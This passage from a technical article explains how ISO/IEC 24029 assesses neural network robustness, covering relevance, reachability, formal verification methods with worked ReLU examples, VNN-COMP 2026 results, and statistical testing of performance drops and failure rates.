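| Training | Ordinary digits | Digits with adversarial noise | Digits altered so that the right answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
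| With noisy digits | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| With both kinds of altered digit at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on noise made the network stable but lowered its score by 22 points on the digits whose meaning had changed. Training on both noisy and changed digits recovered more than half of that loss, but the network then performed less well on noise. The last two columns are each based on only 100 test images, so differences of a few points in them mean little.

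Each altered image also needed a label for the digit it now showed. The program that produced the images supplied labels, but these were often wrong, and an ordinary network retrained with them fell to 7.9% accuracy on normal digits. When ten people labelled 500 of the images instead, the same retraining left the network at 95.0%. An assessor testing whether a network responds to informative changes will probably also need people's judgements, at least for images.

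### Relevance

A network can give the right label, and keep it under every permitted change, by relying on something that should not matter, such as the road underneath a car. Relevance concerns which parts of the input drive the output. Clause 3.8 of the published Part 2 defines it as the "ordered relative importance of an input's impact on the output", compared with all other inputs. "Input" here means one component, such as a pixel or a sensor reading.

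One simple way to measure the impact of component $i$ is to blank it out and see how much the network's score for its answer changes:

$$r_i(x) = |f(x) - f(x_{-i})|,$$

where $f$ now stands for that score and $x_{-i}$ is the input without component $i$. The assessor sorts the components by $r_i$ and compares the order with the one the developer required. In ISO/IEC's example, the check is whether the pixels that matter most lie on a particular part of the object, such as the wheels of a vehicle. In another, a network predicts that an engine will soon fail, and the developer checks that the prediction follows from something sensible like an overheating alarm. The assessor should specify the domain and the expected result beforehand, or at least the method for evaluating the result.

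ISO/IEC recommends relevance for tasks that a person can also do, because a person can then judge whether the system performs well "for the correct reasons" (published Part 2, clause 5.5.1). Relevance goes further than the other properties, but it also depends on opinion. Two networks can rank the pixels very differently and both be acceptable. Experts may disagree about whether wheels are a better basis than windows, so ISO/IEC advises teams to agree on a way to resolve conflicts, such as voting, but a majority of experts can still be wrong about the network.

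ISO/IEC is more cautious in the December 2025 draft of Part 3. The analysis is valid for one input at a time, and its results can vary widely between inputs. A network that relies on the wheels in one photograph may rely on the road in another where a hedge hides the wheels. ISO/IEC warns that because a person interprets each result subjectively, generalising from these results amplifies that person's bias. This is in tension with the published Part 2, where a relevance criterion covers a domain and ISO/IEC suggests turning human decisions into automated tests as far as possible. Automation makes the check repeatable, but also applies one person's view of a few photographs to thousands that nobody has looked at.

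Even with an agreed ranking, the assessor knows only that the pixels on the wheels affected the answer, not what the network detected there. It could be the round shape or just the dark colour of the tyres.

### Reachability

Reachability describes whether an agent controlled by a neural network can reach a given set of states in a given environment. It is the property for networks whose outputs influence their later inputs, such as a network that steers a car. A classifier is different because its label for one photograph usually has no influence on the next photograph it receives.

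The agent and its environment form a closed loop. At each moment $t$ the agent senses the state of the environment, $s_t$, and the network chooses an action, $f(s_t)$. The environment then moves to a new state,

$$s_{t+1} = E(s_t, f(s_t)),$$

where $E$ is a model of how the environment responds. The agent senses the new state and the cycle repeats. Starting from a set of initial states, the assessor asks whether any sequence of steps leads into a set of failure states, or whether the agent arrives in a set of goal states. For a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, the failure states are collisions.

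The assessor therefore has to specify the environment model, the states of interest and normally the initial states, although a formal method can instead find the initial states from which the requirement holds. If the environment involves chance, the result is a probability, such as a collision in fewer than one in a million encounters. Both kinds of result depend on how accurate the model is, so a proof that assumes the other pilot flies straight does not cover a pilot who turns.

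The loop matters because small errors can add up. Suppose a steering network makes ten decisions a second and each moves the car 2 centimetres too far to the left. After five seconds the car is a metre out of position. A second network could make the same small errors but steer back when the car drifts, which would make them harmless. A test on separate images cannot distinguish the two networks. This is why ISO/IEC states in the published Part 2 that reachability can express safety properties "that go beyond input-output properties".

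The draft of Part 3 describes reachability as a variation of stability or sensitivity in which the inputs form a coherent sequence. This fits avoiding failure states reasonably well, since the concern there is drift, but it fits reaching goal states less well. An agent required to reach a certain place may have to act quite differently in each environment, so the requirement is not about keeping its output the same. Somebody also has to choose the goal states, and for the CoinRun agent that choice determines what counts as success.

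The draft also warns that sampling can miss the sequences that lead to the states in question. With five possible actions, just 20 steps allow up to $5^{20}$ action sequences, or about 95 trillion. The draft therefore recommends statistical methods for this purpose only when the network's output space is small enough and enough sequences are sampled to cover the possibilities properly.

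## Formal methods: proving a property over a region of inputs

A team that tests rotated copies of a photograph will always leave some angles in between untested. A formal method covers all of them at once by analyzing the network's formula instead of running the network on examples. According to the introduction to the published Part 2, the team first defines a mathematical model of the system, then states the requirement mathematically, and finally applies a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

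Formal methods require a model that "precisely captures all possible behaviours of the system" (published Part 2, introduction). Such a model is often difficult to build in engineering, but a trained network is already a formula with known weights. Modelling becomes difficult again when the claim also covers a camera, a road or another pilot.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has one input, two processing elements and one output:

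$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the non-linear function in a great many networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose $x$ is a change in the brightness of a photograph of a car, and $y$ is the network's score for "car" minus its highest score for any other label. The label stays "car" as long as $y$ is above 0, so stability means that

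$$y > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } -\varepsilon \le x \le \varepsilon.$$

This network is simple enough to solve directly. For any $x$, at most one of the two ReLU terms is above 0, and their sum is $|x|$, so $y = 1 - |x|$. The requirement therefore holds whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 1. Nobody can simplify a network with millions of weights this way, but knowing the answer here makes it easy to see where each method succeeds.

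### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation passes a whole set of inputs through the network, one layer at a time. A layer's possible outputs usually form a complicated shape, so the method replaces that shape with a simpler one that contains it. The simplest choice is an interval, which is a lowest and a highest value for each element.

If $\varepsilon = 0.4$, $x$ lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so each ReLU term lies between 0 and 0.4. In the worst case both equal 0.4, so $y \ge 1 - 0.4 - 0.4 = 0.2$. That is above 0, so the label stays "car" for all of the infinitely many brightness changes in the range.

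At $\varepsilon = 0.6$ the same calculation gives only $y \ge -0.2$, which doesn't show whether the label can change. The calculation bounds each term separately, ignoring that both depend on the same $x$. It therefore allows both terms to equal 0.6 together, which would require $x$ to be 0.6 and −0.6 at the same time.

One remedy is to split the range at 0. For $x$ between 0 and 0.6, the second term is 0 and the interval calculation gives $y \ge 0.4$. The negative half gives the same bound, so the two halves together prove the requirement. Programs automate this by splitting any region whose bound is inconclusive and trying again on the pieces, a procedure called branch and bound. Halving the range of each of 20 inputs produces about a million pieces. To deal with this, the French tool PyRAT splits the inputs on small problems, but on larger networks it splits on whether individual ReLUs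 are on or off (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

The other remedy is a better shape. Between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the graph of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ never rises above the straight line joining its two ends, so

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le \frac{x + \varepsilon}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \le \frac{-x + \varepsilon}{2}.$$

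Adding these cancels the $x$ terms and leaves $y \ge 1 - \varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$ this proves $y \ge 0.4$ without any splitting. Most leading tools use straight-line bounds of this kind, or related shapes that also keep track of shared inputs. In larger networks, the small gap between line and curve at each ReLU grows from layer to layer, so the tools combine better shapes with splitting.

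At $\varepsilon = 1.2$ the straight-line bound is −0.2. A negative bound does not by itself prove that the requirement fails, so tools also search for an input that violates it. Here $x = 1.1$ gives $y = -0.1$, a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network on that input.

### Solvers

A solver is a general-purpose program for finding values that satisfy a list of conditions. The team gives it the network, the permitted inputs and the opposite of the requirement:

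$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \quad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \quad y = 1 - a - b, \quad -\varepsilon \le x \le \varepsilon, \quad y \le 0.$$

If some $x$ satisfies all of these, it is a counterexample. If the solver establishes that none does, the requirement holds.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines logic with arithmetic. Each ReLU is either on or off, so our network has four combinations to check. With the first on and the second off, $y = 1 - x$, so $y \le 0$ requires $x \ge 1$, which contradicts the bound on $x$ at $\varepsilon = 0.6$. The other three combinations also lead to contradictions, which proves that $y > 0$ throughout the region.

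The number of combinations doubles with every ReLU, so a network with 300 ReLUs has $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Solvers avoid checking most of them by working out why one combination failed and ruling out all others that would fail for the same reason. NeuralSAT, a tool from George Mason University, combines this technique with abstract interpretation. Even so, hard problems can take too long to solve in practice.

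Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) turns the question into a search for the lowest possible $y$. For each ReLU it adds a switch $z$ that can only be 0 or 1. The conditions for the first one are

$$a \ge 0, \quad a \ge x, \quad a \le \varepsilon z, \quad a \le x + \varepsilon(1 - z).$$

With $z = 1$ they force $a = x$, and with $z = 0$ they force $a = 0$. The program finds a minimum of 0.4 at $\varepsilon = 0.6$, which proves the property. At $\varepsilon = 1.2$ it finds −0.2 and the input that produces it. If we let $z$ take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes far easier and the answer is the straight-line bound described above. MILP programs typically start with this easier problem and fix the switches one at a time as needed, so the same doubling applies to them.

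Both encodings are exact only for piecewise-linear networks, such as ReLU networks. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid need an approximation, and so does multiplying two values that both depend on the input. The published Part 2 describes a separate encoding, in clause 6.1.1.3, that translates networks whose internal values are all binary into a formula of pure logic.

### Soundness and completeness

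A method is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a proof or a counterexample.

Plain interval bounds are sound but not complete. For our network, they prove the requirement only when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, the requirement holds, but the bounds remain inconclusive however long the program runs. Adding splits and a search for counterexamples can make the method complete for ReLU networks, as PyRAT's developers say it does for their tool. In practice, though, a complete method can still run out of time before it reaches a result.

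SobolBox, a tool from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, uses an unsound method. It tries many inputs, refines the most extreme results, and reports success if no output it has found breaks the requirement. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound" (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In our example, a tool that tried only −0.9, 0 and 0.9 would wrongly report success at $\varepsilon = 1.2$.

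A program can also be unsound even when its method is sound in theory. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool for teaching and comparison, uses theoretically sound bounds, but the organisers penalised 14 of its answers on a set of 100 problems whose solutions they already knew.

Rounding is a subtler problem, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers keep a limited number of digits. A program that stores about seven digits turns an input of 0.99999999 into 1, and our network then outputs 0 instead of a tiny positive number. In earlier competitions, the organisers allowed counterexamples to break the conditions by a small margin, so one tool could prove a requirement while another refuted it, and both could count as right. In 2026 they began checking counterexamples against the exact conditions. A counterexample whose output is within 0.0001 of the limit still earns points,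 but it can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the reference program used for checking also rounds its numbers.

### The largest stable region

So far the team has picked $\varepsilon$ and asked whether the requirement holds. It can also ask how large $\varepsilon$ can be while the requirement still holds. The term for this goal in Part 1 is "maximum stable space", which appears in the table of contents of the preview.

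Our network is stable for every $x$ strictly between −1 and 1. An assessor who doesn't know this can still bound the limit from below and above. Interval bounds prove stability for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, so the limit is at least 0.5, and the counterexample at 1.1 shows that it is at most 1.1. Better bounds raise the lower figure, and a better search for counterexamples reduces the upper one. Wang and colleagues likewise describe formal verification as giving lower bounds on robustness and adversarial testing as giving upper bounds.

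The two figures can stay far apart for real networks, so honest reporting includes both. Reporting only the proved radius may make a network look less robust than it is, especially if the verification tool is poor. Comparing two networks by proved radius can therefore favour the one that is easier to analyse.

A single $\varepsilon$ also describes the region only crudely. If the formula were $y = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the label would stay the same under darkening down to −1 but under brightening only up to 0.5. The largest symmetric range is ±0.5, which leaves out half of the safe darkening. With thousands of pixels, the true region can have almost any shape, and nobody computes it exactly.

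### Reachability analysis

For a network that controls something, the team also needs a model of the environment. Suppose our network steers a cart along a track. The input $x$ is now the cart's position, the output $y$ sets its speed, and each step moves the cart by half of $y$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\, y_t.$$

The cart starts at a position between −0.4 and 0.4, and there is a wall at position 1. The question is whether the cart can hit the wall.

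Reachability analysis computes the set of positions the cart can occupy after one step, then after two, and so on. With plain intervals, $y$ lies between 0.2 and 1 at first, so the cart moves by 0.1 to 0.5 and ends up between −0.3 and 0.9. Repeating the calculation puts it between −0.4 and 1.4 after the second step. This range includes the wall, so the result is inconclusive, although the cart's actual position after two steps is always between 0.35 and 0.85. The calculation ignores the dependence of speed on position at both steps, and the second error builds on the first. Over hundreds of steps, the accumulated error can make the computed set useless.

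A team can avoid the build-up by finding a set that the cart never leaves. If the cart's position is at least −1 and less than 1, its next position is too. Proving this for one step therefore proves it for any number of steps. The 2026 competition included 12 problems on safety certificates that use this idea, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each problem covered the whole permitted range of states. The best three tools solved all 12, though the networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights).

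Like any reachability result, the proof holds only for the modelled environment, so it does not cover a cart that slips on wet rails.

### Model checking

Model checking suits systems with a finite number of states. The team describes the states, the possible moves between them, and a requirement on sequences of moves, such as "the cart never hits the wall" or "the cart eventually comes within 0.1 of it". The program explores every state the system can get to. If it finds a violation, it returns the sequence of moves that led there, which is useful for fixing the fault. (Clause 3.16 of the published Part 2 defines model checking as "formal expression of a theory", which sounds more like a definition of a model.)

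The main obstacle is the number of states. To apply the method to the cart, the team would have to divide the track into short sections and record every section the cart could enter from each one. This is easy with a hundred sections, but a state made up of six quantities with a hundred levels each has $10^{12}$ combinations. Coarser levels reduce the number, but they may allow moves the real system can't make, so the checker may report violations that never happen.

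Recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one input to the next, can have infinitely many states. In clause 6.1.1.4 of the published Part 2, ISO/IEC describes training a finite "shadow model" to imitate the network, then checking the shadow model instead. A proof about the shadow model applies to the network only where the two agree. If the team has only tested that agreement, it has not proved the property for the network.

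### How far verification reaches

The best public evidence on how verification scales comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verification tools. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a requirement and a time limit. The organisers ran 13 tools on rented cloud computers of similar cost. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, won as it had in 2025. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving that the requirement held in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182.

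That percentage overstates performance, because almost a third of the problems involve tiny sentence classifiers. The winner's results on some of the sets are more informative.

| Task | Parameters | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
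| Recognising objects indoors | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifying small photographs (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classifying large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying images with small transformers | under 80,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's parameter count doesn't reliably indicate how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the transformers, yet the winner solved all the VGG-16 problems. Some of those problems allowed only a single pixel to vary, and such a narrow change leaves most ReLUs fixed on or off.

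The size of the region matters just as much. In the indoor set, the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A robot's camera will normally shake far more than that, so a robot maker could not base a robustness claim on the 93 proofs, even though they are valid.

Training can make networks easier to verify. One set of test cases came from six image classifiers that RWTH Aachen University had trained to be easier to verify. One network classified 57% of unaltered small photographs correctly. The researchers could prove for only 35% of the photographs that the network's answer was correct and would stay the same if each colour value changed by up to 8 on a scale of 255. Even for these six networks, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 cases with 1,000 seconds per image.

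The competition also tests the tools' reliability, with mixed results. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN, in a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding program, came second and had none. Running the network easily exposes a wrong counterexample, but a wrong proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. An assessor who relies on a proof today should at least run a second tool.

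### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are especially hard to verify. The published ISO/IEC 24029-2 identifies their self-attention layers as the most challenging part (clause 6.1.1.5). These layers combine information from every position in the input and multiply values that depend on that same input. Simple bounds on such products are loose. For example, if $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $x$ times $x$ is never below 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two factors as unrelated and gives a lower bound of −1.

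The transformers in the competition had two or three layers and classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Each colour value could change by at most 1 on the 255 scale. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winning tool reported 123. But the set's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, and they warned that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets, so 123 is the safer figure.

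Work on language models uses weaker guarantees. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for BERT-tiny, a text classifier with 4.4 million parameters, and GPT-2, a language model with 124 million. The GPT-2 results concern whether the predicted next word, or piece of a word, stays the same under small changes. The BERT-tiny results concern changes to the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network, not changes to the words themselves.

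The researchers widened their computed bounds by a safety factor, because smaller factors let some cases pass that should have failed. With a factor of 2, they found no errors in 450 checks by sampling and adversarial search. At one radius, that factor also reduced the share of verified cases from 54% to 40%. The results are useful, but they fall short of a proof because the safety factor was chosen by testing. Other researchers are working on tighter bounds, as in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026).

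ISO/IEC acknowledges in the introduction to the published Part 2 that scale can be a problem, but maintains that formal methods "are still applicable to all types of neural networks". This is true in that somebody has applied a formal method to each main type, but it can mislead a team with a particular product. Formal methods can handle a small collision-avoidance network, or an image classifier if the permitted changes to the image are narrow enough. A team should not plan on getting a proof about the whole of a current language model, which is far larger than GPT-2.

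### What a proof covers

A proof shows that the network meets the requirement as written, which may not be what the team wanted. With the handwritten digits in the previous section, for example, the label was guaranteed to stay the same even though people thought the right answer had changed.

The sentence classifiers show another. One, for example, must recognise when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human. For each sentence, the researchers produced variants with the same meaning, including some written by a language model. A second language model turned each variant into a list of numbers, and the researchers drew the smallest box containing all the lists. The proof covers every point in the box, but many of those points correspond to no sentence, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside the box. The proof covers the small classifier but not the language model that produces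 its input.

ISO/IEC recommends "relevant proxy specifications" for changes in conditions such as weather and lighting (published Part 2, clause 5.1). For an elaborate proxy in another competition set, researchers trained a network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits and joined it to the classifier. The winner settled all 72 problems, 64 of them with proofs. Each proof covers the slanted digits that the generator can produce from certain settings, so its value depends on how closely those digits resemble real slanted handwriting. No verification tool can check this resemblance, because it is not part of the formula.

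Formal methods can express properties other than stability. A team can require a network's output to rise whenever a certain input rises, which would catch the tumour network that gives the same size after the tumour has grown. This requirement compares two runs of a network, which the competition's standard format could not directly express until this year's version. In one set of 50 problems comparing two runs of collision-avoidance networks, the best tools found counterexamples for all 50.

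Someone still has to think of the requirement to be proved. Given an accurate model of CoinRun and a fast enough method, a team could prove that an agent always reaches the right-hand end of the level. The proof would be just as valid if the agent ignored the coin. Checking that agent against a requirement to reach the coin wherever it is would produce a counterexample, but the team could write that requirement only if they had already considered that the coin might move.

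## Statistical methods: measuring performance drops and failure rates

A statistical method runs the network on a sample of inputs and measures how well it performs. This works for any network a team can run, including language models far too large for a formal proof. The results are uncertain because the team observes the network only on the sampled inputs. ISO/IEC warns in clause 4.2 of the published Part 1 that the inputs in a test are unlikely to vary enough "to provide any guarantees on system performance".

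### Performance measures in Part 1

A longer preview of Part 1 on the website of the distributor iTeh Standards contains all of clause 5, which covers statistical methods. According to ISO/IEC, the team has to choose the test data, the network's settings (such as how finely to round its weights), the metrics, and a method for reaching a decision.

Clause 5.3.2, "Contrastive measures", briefly describes the basic comparison. The team measures performance on a reference dataset and then on one or more datasets that represent the changed circumstances. The system counts as robust if the drop in performance is small enough.

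Whether a network passes a robustness test can depend on how its error is measured. For networks that output a number, ISO/IEC lists the root mean square error, the largest error, and the correlation between true and predicted values. Suppose a network measures 100 tumours and is wrong by 1 millimetre on 99 of them and by 20 millimetres on the last. Its root mean square error is about 2.2 millimetres, which gives little hint of the one dangerous mistake.

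The list for classifiers is much longer, partly because plain accuracy can mislead when one class is rare. Suppose a factory tests a network on 1,000 parts, 50 of them defective. In good light the network finds 40 of the 50 and raises no false alarms, so its accuracy is 99%. In poor light it classifies every part as sound, and its accuracy is 95%. A test that allows accuracy to drop by up to six percentage points would pass this network, even though it finds no defects in poor light. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of defective and sound parts classified correctly, falls from 90% to 50%.

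### Five approaches in the draft of Part 3

The December 2025 draft of Part 3 describes five statistical approaches. The clause numbers in the public copy do not match its cross-references, so it is safer to find clauses by title.

| Approach | Data | Result | Pass mark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Inputs under normal and changed conditions, with correct answers | Fall in a performance metric | Largest acceptable drop | Absolute |
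| Targeted test of a known perturbation | Inputs and changed copies of them, often without correct answers | Share of test cases that fail | Largest acceptable failure rate | Absolute |
| Separability | Ordinary inputs | Estimate of the smallest change that alters the decision | None | Comparison of networks |
| Statistical reliability engineering | Ordinary inputs and a rule for generating perturbations | Estimated probability of a violation | Critical probability | Absolute |
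| Curvature | Training data and the network's outputs | Curvature of the outputs | None | Comparison of networks |

For each absolute verdict, the team must set the threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the domain, the specific use, existing knowledge and good practice. The system "shall be considered robust" for that property if the measured result is below the threshold (December 2025 draft of Part 3, "Thresholding process"). Tamponi and colleagues recommend less tolerance for riskier uses, such as clinical decisions.

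ISO/IEC writes that the separability and curvature methods "should be used to compare robustness of different models and not in isolation" (same draft). Since this is only a recommendation, a company could publish a verdict on a model's robustness based on curvature, without comparing it to other models, and still conform.

### Three types of dataset

A team using a formal method writes down the change that the network must withstand, whereas a team using a statistical method often represents that change in the data. The draft clause "Datasets needed for robustness assessment" describes three types of dataset, which the company with the German speech recogniser could use as follows.

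A common dataset is a set of inputs that represents one domain, such as ordinary recordings of German speakers. It contains no disturbed recordings, so the company has a program add noise during the test. This is cheap and repeatable, but it tests only the kind of noise the program can produce.

Instance-level contrastive data consist of pairs, such as recordings of the same person reading the same sentence in a quiet room and in a kitchen. ISO/IEC recommends "minimal pairs", which differ only in the property under test. Kitchen recordings will rarely meet this standard, since people tend to raise their voices over noise, but the pairs are close enough for a team to attribute most new errors to the kitchen.

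Set-level contrastive data are two separate collections, which may differ in size and source. The company might compare dictation from offices with interviews from the street. The two sets must differ mainly in noise, the property under test, but street interviews also contain more slang and interruptions. If the recogniser does six points worse on the interviews, the noise may account for only two of those points. Conversely, easier vocabulary in the noisy set could hide the effect of the noise.

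The company must document and justify how it acquired the data, including any program that selected, generated or changed them. It should also ensure, as far as is practical, that the content of the test sets is independent of the training set. A recogniser trained on a speaker's voice may handle noise behind that voice better than noise behind a stranger's.

### A measured drop and its uncertainty

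Suppose the company also makes a recogniser for single spoken commands, so each answer is either right or wrong. The recogniser gets 94% of 1,000 normal recordings right and 89% of 1,000 noisy ones. The measured drop is five percentage points, below the company's threshold of six, so the recogniser is robust to this noise under the rule in the draft.

Another 2,000 recordings would give a slightly different figure. If the two sets are independent random samples, the usual 95% confidence interval for the drop, in percentage points, is

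$$5 \pm 1.96 \times 100\sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{1000} + \frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{1000}} \approx 5 \pm 2.4,$$

or from about 2.6 to 7.4. An interval calculated this way contains the true drop in about 95% of repeated tests. Here it extends well above six, so the data are compatible with a recogniser that breaks the company's own limit. If the company required the whole interval to lie below six, it would need about 6,000 recordings of each kind to pass with the same measured drop.

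Testing the same 1,000 recordings with and without added noise usually narrows the interval, because it removes chance differences between the two sets. The interval is narrowest when the noise turns 50 right answers into wrong ones and corrects none. Even then, it runs from about 3.6 to 6.4 percentage points, which is not entirely below the threshold.

ISO/IEC does not ask for a confidence interval in any threshold clause of the December 2025 draft of Part 3. The rule for performance drops compares "the measured performance drop" with the threshold. The term "confidence intervals" appears only in an example about bootstrap resampling, in which the team draws many new training sets from the original data and retrains the network on each. The spread of the results reflects the training procedure, but the company wants to know how much noise degrades the one network it sells.

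Clause 5.1 of the published Part 1 calls for "an appropriate statistical test" when deciding whether a network is robust enough. For classifier metrics, the draft of Part 3 refers to ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), which also has a clause on significance tests, including the McNemar test for paired right-or-wrong results. Because the draft refers to that document for its metrics, a team could take the accuracy formula and skip the tests.

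A rule based only on the measured drop also creates an incentive to use small test sets. If the recogniser's true drop were eight points, it would pass the six-point limit about 6% of the time with 1,000 recordings of each kind, but more than a quarter of the time with 100 of each. The draft sets no minimum sample size.

Testing many conditions creates the opposite problem. ISO/IEC requires the team to evaluate each perturbation separately where possible, as well as meaningful combinations. Suppose the true drop is five points in each of ten conditions, and the company tests each with its own 2,000 recordings. The recogniser meets the limit in every condition, but it would pass all ten tests less than one time in ten. The 2022 document on classifiers includes corrections for multiple comparisons, which would help.

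Testing at a single noise level also doesn't show how performance changes as noise increases. A network that loses one point in mild noise and 20 in slightly stronger noise may be a worse choice than one that loses four points in both. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a measure for networks that output numbers. For a perturbation of a given size, it suggests an upper bound on the mean squared error that holds with high probability. The method needs only the network's inputs and outputs. The paper also introduces robustness curves for comparing robustness within and between datasets.

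### Targeted tests of a known perturbation

A team that can model a disturbance can test the network's response to it directly. The draft's main example is CheckList, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues published in 2020. A program changes each sentence in a broad set, for example by swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors or by adding random web addresses to the end of social media posts. The network fails a case if its output changes, and the result is the percentage of cases that fail.

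Researchers call this metamorphic testing. It compares two outputs of the same network, so nobody has to supply the correct answer. The speech company could run such a test on a million untranscribed recordings, which would reduce the sampling error to almost nothing.

The disadvantage is that a wrong answer passes if it stays the same, as in any test of stability alone. The failure rate and the performance drop can therefore give conflicting results on the same data. Suppose that, out of 1,000 answers, noise turns 60 right ones wrong and 60 wrong ones right. Accuracy does not drop, but at least 12% of the outputs have changed. ISO/IEC notes in clause 6.1 of the published Part 1 that "a robust system can be unstable and a stable system can be not robust".

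ISO/IEC considers targeted tests especially useful for stability, sensitivity and reachability within the domain, and measuring performance drops especially useful for out-of-distribution robustness. This division is sensible. For example, no program could turn the German of Germany into Austrian German well enough for a targeted test, because the two don't differ by a simple transformation, but the company can collect Austrian recordings and measure the drop in performance.

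For reachability, the draft cites statistical methods that estimate how likely a program is to reach a particular state. The team would run the network in its environment many times and count how often it reaches that state. The pass mark is again a percentage, so the team must decide beforehand whether reaching it is a failure.

### The smallest change that alters a decision

A targeted test fixes the perturbation in advance. In the draft clause "Assessment through separability metrics", ISO/IEC instead describes estimating a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that would change the network's decision. The idea is that a network can be more robust when the data of different classes are far apart.

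The method in the draft relies on a local Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steeply the network's scores can change near an input. Let $g(x)$ be the score for the network's chosen label minus the highest score for any other, and let $L$ be the constant. Then

$$|g(x') - g(x)| \le L\, d(x, x'),$$

so the label cannot change until the input has moved a distance of at least $g(x)/L$.

The lopsided example network from the previous section, $g(x) = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, has a margin of 1 at $x = 0$. The slope has size 2 when the photograph gets brighter and 1 when it gets darker, so $L = 2$ and the label is safe up to a change of 0.5, which is the exact limit for this network.

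$L$ is harder to find for a large network, so the method estimates it from samples using extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate how high a river might rise from its highest recorded floods. The estimate may be too low if the samples miss the steepest part of the network. A team that happened to sample only darker photographs would take $L$ to be 1 and call the label safe up to a change of 1, although brightening the photograph by 0.5 is enough to reach the boundary. The method therefore estimates a lower bound without the guarantee that a formal method would give. This is a good reason for ISO/IEC to recommend it only for comparing networks.

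### The probability of a violation

Suppose a network passes 3,000 targeted tests without a single failure. Its true failure rate, $p$, may still be above zero. The largest rate that would produce no failures at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1 - p)^{3000} = 0.05,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.001$. The team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. To reach one in a million, it would need about three million tests without a failure.

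This calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the company makes 3,000 recordings by adding 100 noises to each of 30 original recordings, it learns little about new speakers. In the extreme case, all versions of an original pass or fail together, and the company can say only that fewer than about 10% of originals would fail.

In the draft clause "Assessment through statistical reliability engineering", ISO/IEC describes ways to estimate the probability of rare failures with fewer runs. Tit, Furon and Rousset's 2021 method simulates samples of rare events. The network counts as locally robust if its estimated probability of failure is below a critical level. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a very rare event into a series of less rare ones.

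Multilevel splitting works roughly like this. The team draws 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph and looks at the margin $g$, which is below 0 when the label has changed. Perhaps none of the copies fail, but 10% have a margin below 0.8. The team keeps those 100 and makes random variations of them until it has 1,000 copies that all have a margin below 0.8. Of these, perhaps 10% fall below 0.65. The team repeats the process, and if the margin reaches 0 after six rounds, the estimate is

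$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 10^{-6}.$$

Producing the variations takes extra runs, but the total can be far below the million runs that ordinary sampling would need, on average, to find one failure. The method depends on the margin shrinking gradually as inputs get closer to a failure. If the failures lie in a small region surrounded by inputs with large margins, the method may concentrate on the wrong area and miss them.

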